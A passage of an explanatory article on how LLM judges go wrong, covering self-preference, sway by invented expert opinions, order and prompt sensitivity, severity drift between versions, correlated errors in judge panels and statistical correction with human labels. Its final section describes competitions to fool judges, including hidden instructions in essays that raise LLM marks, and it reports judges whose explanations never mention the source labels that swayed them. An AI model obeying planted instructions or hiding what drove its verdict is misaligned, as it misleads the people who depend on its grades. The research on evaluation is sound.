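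This design rules out better answers as the explanation, but it doesn't show that models recognise their own work. If a model has wrongly learned that a certain drug is the best treatment, it will recommend that drug when it answers and favour the same recommendation when it judges, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a related objection to earlier studies. A model that gets a question wrong will probably struggle to judge answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. They therefore subtracted one rate from another:

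self-preference = (how often the judge picks its own inferior answer) − (how often it picks another model's similarly inferior answer).

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answer over a correct one 35.3% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers only 6.5 percentage points less often. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, the judge's uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Among Qwen 2.5 models judging general chatbot answers, the remainder was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest models but 11.9 points for the largest.

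But guessing can't explain the result for medical answers. If all eight models had ranked the answers at random, each model's answers would have received an average rank of 4.5 both from that model and from the others, and the bias would have been zero. Shared mistakes or a shared taste in writing could still explain the result.

Judges can also favour answers from models related to them. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both families gained 7.6 percentage points. The average gain across all four families was 6.7 points, and controlling for human verdicts on the answers didn't reduce the effect. Comparing a single judge's support for different families is misleading because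 the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers much more support than other families' answers, partly because Qwen's were the strongest. The Yi judge also favoured its own family, but it gave Yi answers no more support than the rest because they were the weakest.

Familiarity may partly explain the preference. The judges gave each word, or part of a word, about twice as high a probability in a related model's answer as in an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since predictable text might also have another quality that the judge rewards. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a continuing dispute, in which other researchers link self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text.

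The usual remedy is to use a judge from another model family. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the new judge may favour other models from its own family if they are being compared. Family also doesn't reliably predict which models a judge will favour. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model from the same company, by 7. An effect of this size matters most in close contests. Awuni and colleagues' average gain of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking.

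### What other people supposedly think

Around January 2025, No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, published an early test of whether stated opinions sway an LLM judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds. The testers then repeated the comparisons with a prompt in which two invented experts always preferred the story that teachers had judged weaker. The judge changed 75% of its decisions to match the experts, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%. Agreement must have been about 90% before, because every decision that changed had originally matched the teachers'.

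This result is dated, because developers have replaced that model several times. The test was also unusually strong, because the two experts always agreed with each other and were always wrong. No More Marking acknowledges that a judge might reasonably treat an expert's opinion as evidence. An editor who heard that two experienced colleagues preferred the other letter might well read both again. The result is worrying because the judge's own assessment had so little effect on its decisions once it had the experts' opinions.

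Later studies found the same weakness in the models they tested. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), LLM judges assessed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, sometimes after seeing other opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their endorsement of false claims averaged 0.142 with no other opinions and about 0.09 when the other opinions were all correct. It rose to 0.255 when the other opinions were all wrong, and to 0.397 when those wrong opinions also carried a label of authority. The judges therefore gave too much weight to authority when it was wrong.

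The wording and source of an opinion also affect how much it sways a judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested LLM judges of AI agents' work, flatly asserting that the work had a certain fault moved verdicts much more than asking the judge to check for it. Opinions had the most effect when they came from an expert in the field and the least when they came from another LLM judge. On four of five datasets, false claims that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false claims that it had succeeded.

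A judge's explanations are unlikely to reveal that an irrelevant detail affected its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented source labels to answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges almost never acknowledged such labels.

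The simplest remedy is to hide names, sources and earlier verdicts from the judge. This is easy when they are in a separate field but harder when they are in the text itself, where a writer might put them on purpose. Hiding earlier verdicts also conflicts with designs such as *Auto-Arena*'s, in which judges see each other's verdicts before they vote.

### Running the same judge again

A verdict can change even when the text and the prompt stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict. The rate was 2.9% for about half of the pairs and 23.6% for the rest, which were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning.

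The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the share of runs that give the minority verdict, just as it is with two random readers. If that share is 20% and there are no ties, a writer who asked the newspaper to run its judge again would have a 32% chance of getting a different verdict.

Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of runs in the minority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation can remain because of how companies run their models.

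The study probably overstates how unstable judges are in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. He randomised the order of the answers from run to run, so some of the variation was an order effect. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, but this may have been self-preference, because one answer in every pair came from GPT-4o-mini.

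Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict makes the result more stable. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 runs weren't always enough. But the majority shows only which verdict this judge gives most often. Norman and colleagues' most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts from run to run, with a reliability of 0.992, yet its verdict flipped on 18.9% of pairs when the order changed. Repeating its comparisons in the same order would have made the order effect look like a consistent preference between the texts.

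### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt meant to ask for the same thing in different words. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference, and some of the changes may have been due to chance.

A larger experiment varied the prompt more systematically. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. They varied three parts of the prompt:

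- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** no information about marks, the usual spread of marks, or the spread plus a warning that LLMs tend to give marks too close to the average.
- **Strategy:** a mark straight away, separate assessments of several qualities before an overall mark, or a choice of grade band followed by a mark within it.

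Every combination of these gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts, and each model marked every essay with all of them. Corsi and colleagues measured the typical error in marks out of 100, using a formula that gives large errors extra weight:

| University | Best combination of model and prompt | Worst combination | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 | 13.89 | 11.44 |
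| C | 6.40 | 10.19 | 7.02 |

Giving every student the average mark would have been more accurate than using the worst combinations. Even the best combinations were less than two marks more accurate than the average.

The parts of the prompt that mattered differed between models. For Gemini, the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation between prompts. For GPT-5.4, the strategy accounted for 35%, and for Claude, the strategy accounted for 32% and calibration for 24%. So a university can't assume a prompt that works well with one model will work with another. The best prompt also differed between universities.

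The gap between best and worst is an upper limit, because Corsi and colleagues picked the extremes from 81 combinations using the same essays on which they measured the gap. Some of the gap also comes from the choice of model. At University A, for example, the best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude. Most of the changes also did more than reword the prompt. A full rubric gives the judge new information, so some change in the marks is expected. The results are better evidence that designers need to test their prompts than that judges respond to irrelevant details.

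A designer can test several prompts on essays that people have already marked, then check the best one on new essays. Corsi and colleagues set aside 611 essays for that check but haven't yet reported the results.

### Strict judges, general impressions and new versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity, the kind of strictness that lowered agreement on grammar in Kucia and colleagues' study. Twelve LLMs marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

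On the Brazilian essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points. The correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, so a school that chose its judge by correlation would hardly have noticed this difference. On each set of English essays, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people is a little unfair, but on a measure that allows for this, the LLMs were still 8 to 15 times as spread out as the human raters.

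Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. If the human marks are taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite would have wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays at a pass mark of 600. Sunkavalli then compared the judge's marks with people's on 100 essays and added the average difference to its marks on the rest. The share of wrongly failed essays fell to 10%, but the judge now wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong because the judge also ranked the essays differently from the human markers.

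A new version of a model can change its severity overnight. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark moved in every case:

| Change of model | Change in average mark out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

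A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two school years could easily mistake the change in marking for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Newer versions weren't consistently stricter or more lenient, so a school can't apply a standard correction. It can instead keep a fixed set of essays and mark them again with each new version. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change required about 100. Schools can't always stay with an old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

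The study also tested for a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for every separate quality. A marker who loves an essay's argument might also be too generous about its grammar. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that LLMs were somewhat more prone to this than trained people, but the two groups marked different essays on different criteria. In a second comparison, both marked the same two sets of English essays, and the LLMs showed less of the effect. The typical halo score on one set was 0.19 for the LLMs, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second comparison came after the first result was known.

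Whichever group is worse, marking each quality in a separate request is a simple way to reduce the effect in LLMs. When six cheaper models did this, the typical halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It might also help with the problem Kucia and colleagues found, where a detailed rubric made agreement worse when the model marked six qualities at once.

### How often this happens, and whether people do better

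An experiment can show that order affects a judge without showing how often it will affect real decisions. Suppose swapping the order changes a judge's verdict on 20% of close pairs and 1% of unequal ones. If a developer compares two versions of the same chatbot, perhaps 90% of pairs will be close, and the verdict will flip on about 18% of all pairs. If only 10% of pairs are close, as when a strong chatbot faces a weak one, the rate will be about 3%, even though the judge is equally sensitive to order in both cases. Similarly, a preference for markdown does no harm if every writer uses markdown or none does.

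Effects of the same size can also have different consequences. If the newspaper puts its letters in random order, a bias towards the first position will sometimes help a writer and sometimes hurt, so it will roughly cancel out over many letters. A preference for bullet points won't cancel out, because it will always help the writers who use them.

Few of these studies ran the same tests on people, and the existing comparisons don't consistently favor people or LLMs. In No More Marking's records of more than 37 million human comparisons, people chose the text on the left 51% of the time, so they had almost no overall preference for either side. But we can't infer from this how often a teacher would choose differently if the texts were swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Trained raters were far more consistent than LLMs in how strictly they marked, but they may be more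 prone to the halo effect. In Kucia and colleagues' study, word count was also more closely related to human marks than to the model's.

Trained raters are also a demanding standard, because in many schools an LLM would replace a single teacher grading a large pile of essays. In the university grading records, marks drifted downwards as graders worked through a pile. To find out whether an LLM would be fairer than that teacher, someone would have to give the teacher the same essays twice, changing the order and formatting the second time, and count how many marks changed.

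## What panels of judges and human spot checks can correct

A panel of LLM judges can cancel out its members' separate mistakes, but not the ones they share. Current models share so many mistakes that nine of them can provide only about as much information as two independent judges. Human readers can correct more. If people read a few hundred randomly chosen texts, simple arithmetic can remove a judge's bias from an average or a pass rate, though not from its verdicts on single texts. Using the judge this way saves some human reading, but usually less than half.

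### Averaging removes only separate mistakes

Suppose three LLM judges score a letter to a newspaper, and the editor would give it a 6. The judges give it 7, 5 and 6, so their errors cancel and the mean is 6. Now suppose the letter has neat bullet points, which all three judges overrate. They give it 8, 6 and 7, so the mean is 7, a point too high.

The effective number of votes measures how much of a panel's work is duplicated. If n judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at r, then

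effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.44, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 2.3 here.

The formula is exact for average scores and a rough guide for majority votes. It doesn't account for a constant bias that all the judges share, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation between judges. If all nine judges score every letter a point too high, r could still be 0, even though the panel's average would be a point too high.

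### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which answer is better, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, as in the example above. On 1,000 items from MNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. A hundred people had labelled each MNLI item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

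The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On RewardBench, the panel was right on 92.7% and the best single judge on 95.5%. A panel can still be useful, because Kohli needed the correct answers to find out which judge was best. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. But a designer who already has a few hundred human labels might do better to use them to choose one good judge than to pay for nine.

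Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than the judges' agreement suggests. When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong in only about 0.02% of such cases. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. The newspaper could reasonably have its editors read only the letters that divide the panel, but some bad letters would get through.

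Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings, since people often disagreed about the MNLI items too. But that can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

Mixing models from different companies hardly helps. Errors correlated at about 0.39 between model families, compared with 0.44 within a family, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more reliable judges, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have reached. On MNLI, the first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and the last four added very little.

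Asking one judge many times cannot replace a panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated verdicts add little when their errors are correlated.

People share mistakes too, though perhaps fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of items with 100 human labels each. This comparison favours people because the majority human label counted as correct, even if most people had misread the sentence.

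### Panels on less clear-cut tasks

Kohli's tasks have short, fixed answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to essays. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, studied simulated debates, which are closer to persuasive writing. Six models from three companies judged whether the responses were informative, well supported, relevant and clear. The judges often agreed with one another, but their consensus didn't reliably match the official human annotations.

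In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round. The system was supposed to argue back, but it gave more evidence for the user's claim. The human annotators failed this response on all four criteria, but all six LLM judges passed it on all four. When every judge makes the same mistake, neither a majority vote nor any other rule that uses only their verdicts can correct it.

The two Claude judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.844. We can't put that number into the formula for effective votes, because judges' scores also correlate when both judges are right. Judges based on a much smaller Llama model correlated with the other six at only 0.17 to 0.27, so their scores were less redundant. Low correlation isn't enough to make a judge useful to a panel, because random scores would have no correlation with the others at all. The judge's scores must also be more accurate than guesses.

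### Letting a minority reject a text

If a panel's judges share an error in a known direction, a voting rule can favor the opposite verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge LLM-written comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People had checked the comments written by six of the LLMs. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

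Suppose 925 of 1,000 comments are valid, about the proportion in the study. A judge that approves 96% of the valid comments and rejects 25% of the invalid ones will pass 888 valid and 56 invalid comments. Its pass rate will be 94.4%, close to the true 92.5%, even though it missed three quarters of the invalid comments.

A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the judges were too lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. The largest error in the six systems' estimated pass rates was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority vote. Much of the majority vote's original error came from missing and badly formatted verdicts; it was 14.8 points before the researchers repaired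 them.

The veto is much more accurate for estimating pass rates than for judging single comments. On the 1,000 comments above, it would wrongly reject about 42 valid ones and wrongly approve about 52 invalid ones. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimated pass rate would be about 93.5%, close to the true rate of about 92.5%. But about 42 of the 65 comments it rejected would be valid. A developer could use it to compare two systems, but it is too inaccurate for a teacher to use when deciding which comments pupils see.

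The veto also requires human labels. Jain and colleagues used them to set the number of votes at four, and did so on the same six systems for which they report the error. A veto would increase the error if the judges were already too strict, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the Brazilian essays.

### Learning a judge's error rates from earlier systems

Jain and colleagues also corrected the pass rate directly. If a judge approves a share a of valid texts and rejects a share c of invalid ones, and a share g of all the texts are valid, then

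judge's pass rate = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c).

A developer who has learned a and c from earlier systems can solve this for g. If a is 0.96, c is 0.25 and the judge passes 94.4% of a new system's texts, then g = (0.944 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 92%. But if c is really 0.20, g is 90%. When a judge catches few bad texts, a small error in a or c causes a noticeable error in the estimate of g.

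The researchers fitted this equation to all 14 judges at once, using a regression anchored to the human labels. In six tests, each calibrated on five systems and tested on the sixth, the average error was 1.2 percentage points. They describe this as twice as good as the veto, but the comparison favors the regression because the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors rather than their average.

The systems were also very similar: five of the six had true pass rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each system's rate from the average of the other five, without a judge, would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The judges roughly halved that error, after people had spent an estimated 200 hours labelling comments from five of the systems.

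The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same when it judges texts from a new system. This assumption could fail if the new system makes subtler mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates but has a version that lets them differ between kinds of text. People can avoid the assumption altogether by reading some of the new system's texts.

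### Correcting a pass rate with 200 human verdicts

Suppose the newspaper wants to know what share of 10,000 old letters are persuasive. An LLM judge passes 80% of them. Editors then read 200 letters chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Editors pass | Editors fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | **140** | **60** | **200** |

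In the sample, the judge passes 80% of the letters and the editors pass 70%. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and subtracting those points from its 80% pass rate for all the letters gives a corrected rate of about 70%. The newspaper can make this correction without knowing why the judge's rate is too high. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The editors' own rate was also 70%, so the judge may seem to have added nothing. It would matter if the sample happened to be unusually good. Suppose the judge had passed 84% of the sampled letters and the editors 73%. Since the judge passed only 80% of the whole archive, the editors' 73% would probably be too high as well. The correction can allow for this:

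corrected rate = editors' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on all letters − judge's rate on the sample).

If w is 0, the newspaper ignores the judge. If w is 1, it subtracts the judge's whole bias, as above. The best weight is usually in between. It equals the rate at which the editors pass letters that the judge passed, minus the rate at which they pass letters that the judge failed. In the table, those rates are 130/160 = 81.25% and 10/40 = 25%, so w is about 0.56. With this weight, the estimate from the lucky sample is 73% + 0.56 × (80% − 84%), or about 70.8%.

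Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can be more precise than the best weighting if it uses only the two sets of pass-or-fail verdicts. The remaining question is how much human reading this saves. The number of human verdicts needed for a given precision is proportional to their variance, which for a pass rate p is p(1 − p):

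- **All letters:** 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210.
- **Letters the judge passed:** 0.8125 × 0.1875 = 0.152.
- **Letters the judge failed:** 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188.

The judge passed 80% of the letters and failed 20%, so the average variance within the two groups is 0.8 × 0.152 + 0.2 × 0.188, or 0.159. Knowing the judge's verdict therefore removes (0.210 − 0.159) / 0.210, or 24%, of the variance. This share is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the editors'. Calculated directly from the table, it is

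(0.65 − 0.80 × 0.70)² / (0.80 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.0081 / 0.0336 ≈ 0.24.

So the newspaper needs about 24% fewer human verdicts, or roughly 153 instead of 200, to get the same precision. If the editors still read all 200, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 5.6. Setting w to 1, which subtracts the judge's whole bias, would reduce the number of verdicts needed by only about 8%.

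The judge and the editors agree on 160 of the 200 letters, or 80%. The saving is lower than that might suggest, because agreement is a poor guide to it. At the same 80% agreement, the saving would be zero if the judge passed every letter and 36% if the judge and the editors each passed half the letters.

The correction also doesn't change any individual verdict. The newspaper now knows that, across the whole archive, the judge has probably passed about 1,500 letters that the editors would fail and failed about 500 that they would pass, but it doesn't know which letters these are.

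Subtracting the effect of one suspected bias is riskier than using human verdicts in this way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test on machine-written summaries in which correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that a judge found from 0.52 to 0.43, because people had rated the longer summaries higher.

### Why a judge rarely doubles the value of human labels

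Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose people would accept a share b of a model's outputs. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no more than a share b, then the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs is at most one half. Even with millions of verdicts from the judge, an unbiased correction can then at most double the effective number of human labels, so 200 labels would be worth at most 400.

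Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge marks 90% of the answers correctly, so it makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model did. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches all 100 wrong answers but also wrongly rejects 100 right ones. Half of its 200 rejections are therefore mistaken.

The 800 answers that the judge passes are all correct, so they have no variance. Half of the 200 that it rejects are correct, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all 1,000 answers. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Even this ideal judge removes only 44% of it, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels without the judge. As the model and the judge both get closer to perfect, this number approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

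The theorem assumes that the judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds. This is meant to describe the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. The assumption doesn't hold for the newspaper's letters, because the editors pass 70% of them and the judge agrees with the editors on 80%. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the saving on the letters, and the saving is small because the correlation is low.

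The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong model judges a weak one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for this correction method rises from two times the labels to four. The theorem assumes that people label a simple random sample. Dividing the texts into groups before sampling can sometimes beat the limit, though it rarely did in Dorner and colleagues' tests.

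In practice, the savings were usually below the limit even when the assumption didn't hold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when it was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts did not double the value of the human ones for any of the six chatbots. These judges are old now, and a current model could save more on the same answers. But a developer testing a new model may again have no judge clearly better than that model.

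Disagreement among readers also limits how many human ratings a judge can save. If two people's ratings correlate at r, even a judge that perfectly predicts average opinion correlates with one person's ratings at only √r. The share of single-person ratings it can save is at most the square of that correlation, which is r. For how natural the Indian-language answers sounded, that limit is about 36%. The actual judges correlated with a person at 0.207, which corresponds to a saving of about 4%. Judges may save the least on the qualities that are most expensive to rate reliably.

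### What goes wrong without a correction

An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks exam answers by comparing them with its own. When a better model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, the judge marks the answer as a mistake. If all the models being ranked answer correctly every question the judge got right, each further correct answer lowers a model's score, and the best model comes last. In a real test, Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of MMLU questions, but as a judge it badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

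By contrast, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random ranked the models almost perfectly, because random mistakes average out over many questions.

High agreement can make a false result more convincing. Suppose two writing courses are equally good, but one teaches pupils to use bullet points, which the judge slightly overrates. Large random errors in the judge's scores would probably hide that small advantage. But if the scores otherwise match the teachers' closely, the advantage will stand out, and one course may wrongly appear better in a statistical test.

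This probably explains a surprising result in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when the quadratic weighted kappa between judge and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo built the biases into the simulated judges, so these rates show what is possible but don't estimate how often false findings occur in published research. Correcting the tests with a random sample of human labels kept the rate of false findings close to 5%.

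### How many texts people should read

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group being compared, and his software refuses to report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the correction to work properly, not for a precise answer. With 30 labels and no judge, a pass rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The numbers needed for smaller margins, if the archive is much larger than the sample, are roughly:

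| 95% margin of error | Editors alone | With the newspaper's judge | With a judge that doubles each label's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 61 | 40 |
| 5 points | 323 | 245 | 161 |
| 3 points | 896 | 680 | 448 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many human labels, with or without an LLM judge. With a better judge, the newspaper can use the figures one column to the right, but it still has to pay for hundreds of human labels if it wants a precise answer.

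Arawjo suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. At 0.4, adding the judge makes the human labels about as informative as one and a half times as many labels without it. The newspaper's judge, at 0.24, falls between the two thresholds. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch gave, its 10,000 verdicts would cost between $4 and $40 and save about 47 human readings. That could be worthwhile if the judge already exists, but hardly so if someone has to spend a week building it.

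### Which texts they should read

The simple correction works only if people read a random sample. If the editors read only the letters on which a panel disagreed, they would find a higher rate of mistakes than in the archive as a whole and would correct the pass rate too far. Reading those letters is a good way to catch bad verdicts, but not to estimate how many there are. To compare two chatbots on the same questions, people should rate both chatbots' answers to each question in the sample.

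The designer also has to keep the sample separate from the texts used to improve the judge. If the designer rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the editors on all 200 letters, the estimated bias will be zero, but the judge may still be too generous on the other 9,800. Arawjo warns that adjusting the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements has this effect.

*Metric Match* chooses texts differently because its aim is to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow people's. Several other LLMs first score every text. A program then draws 20 random sets of, say, 30 texts and calculates how closely the judge's scores match the other models' in each set. People label the set in which this figure is closest to the figure for all the texts. The idea is that a set typical of how LLMs agree with one another will also be typical of how the judge agrees with people.

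Across 15 sets of human ratings, choosing texts this way reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random choice, and matched the accuracy of random choice with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, 25 labels were as useful as 50 chosen at random, which would save about $1,042 if an expert charges $500 an hour and needs five minutes per text.

A team that uses the method only once should expect less benefit. With errors averaged over 40 trials, *Metric Match* beat random choice in 83.8% of comparisons, but it won only 53.8% of the time in single trials. Its advantage was largest with five labels and had mostly disappeared in single trials with 50. The method may also fail where LLMs agree with one another for reasons that people don't share. Because the chosen set is not a simple random sample, the newspaper would need to account for how the program chose it before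 using it for the correction above.

### What to report

For the archive, the newspaper should report the judge's pass rate of 80%, the corrected rate of 70% and its margin of 5.6 points. It should also report the squared correlation of 0.24 and say that editors read 200 randomly chosen letters. Arawjo's checklist also includes the exact model version and prompt, how the designer kept the tuning texts separate, who the human readers were and how well they agreed. A newspaper that used a panel should also report how strongly the judges' errors correlated, as Yang, Hou and Yang recommend.

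*LLJ Cards* covers more of the decisions behind those numbers. Its 45 questions, on five cards, cover the setting, the criteria, the trial stage, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores. Some questions are technical, such as which prompts the designer tried and rejected. Others are about what harm a wrong verdict could do, or whether anyone should be measuring this quality at all. The framework is based on a review of earlier research, not on a test of whether filling in the cards leads to better judges.

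Its most useful recommendation is probably to run a small pilot before judging everything. The pilot should include a random sample and deliberately difficult texts, and the designer should record what counted as good enough to stop making changes. The difficult texts help find faults, and the random sample shows how common those faults are.

*LLJ Cards* also warns that a judge that worked in one setting may not work in another. The newspaper's 10-point correction applies to one judge, one prompt, one archive and one group of editors. If a new version of the model is stricter, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was, the old correction will be wrong. The editors would then need to read a new sample, and any estimate of what the judge saves should count that work.

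## Competitions to find exploits in LLM judges

An exploit-finding competition rewards people for finding texts on which an automated judge fails. Because many people search at once, it is very good at proving that a failure exists, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is. The Kaggle competition "LLMs - You Can't Please Them All" asked for essays that LLM judges would score differently. It revealed a security weakness in the judges and much less about differences in taste. A later test at the Wharton School found that simple hidden instructions barely changed the marks given by most leading models, with one clear exception, but greatly raised those given by a smaller model.

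### Experts against an essay scorer

People were trying to fool automated graders before LLM judges existed. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, developed a program called e-rater to score essays. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to trick it. They explained in detail how the program worked and asked the experts to write answers to GRE essay questions that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers also scored the essays, and the researchers measured each writer's success by the gap between the readers' scores and e-rater's.

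The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Scores that are too high are more worrying, since no test taker wants a lower score. The result also makes sense for a program that measures features of a text, such as its length or vocabulary, because adding those features to a bad text is easier than writing a good text without them.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might give inaccurate scores if it were the only scorer in an important exam. The obvious protection is to add a human reader, who would probably notice an empty essay whatever features it had. ETS also changed the program, and *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the research, reports that newer versions flag the problematic kind of essay.

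But flagging known tricks doesn't remove the weakness behind them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that fills incoherent essays with the features that automated scorers measure. Several scorers gave such essays high marks. A letter to the newspaper in this style might read:

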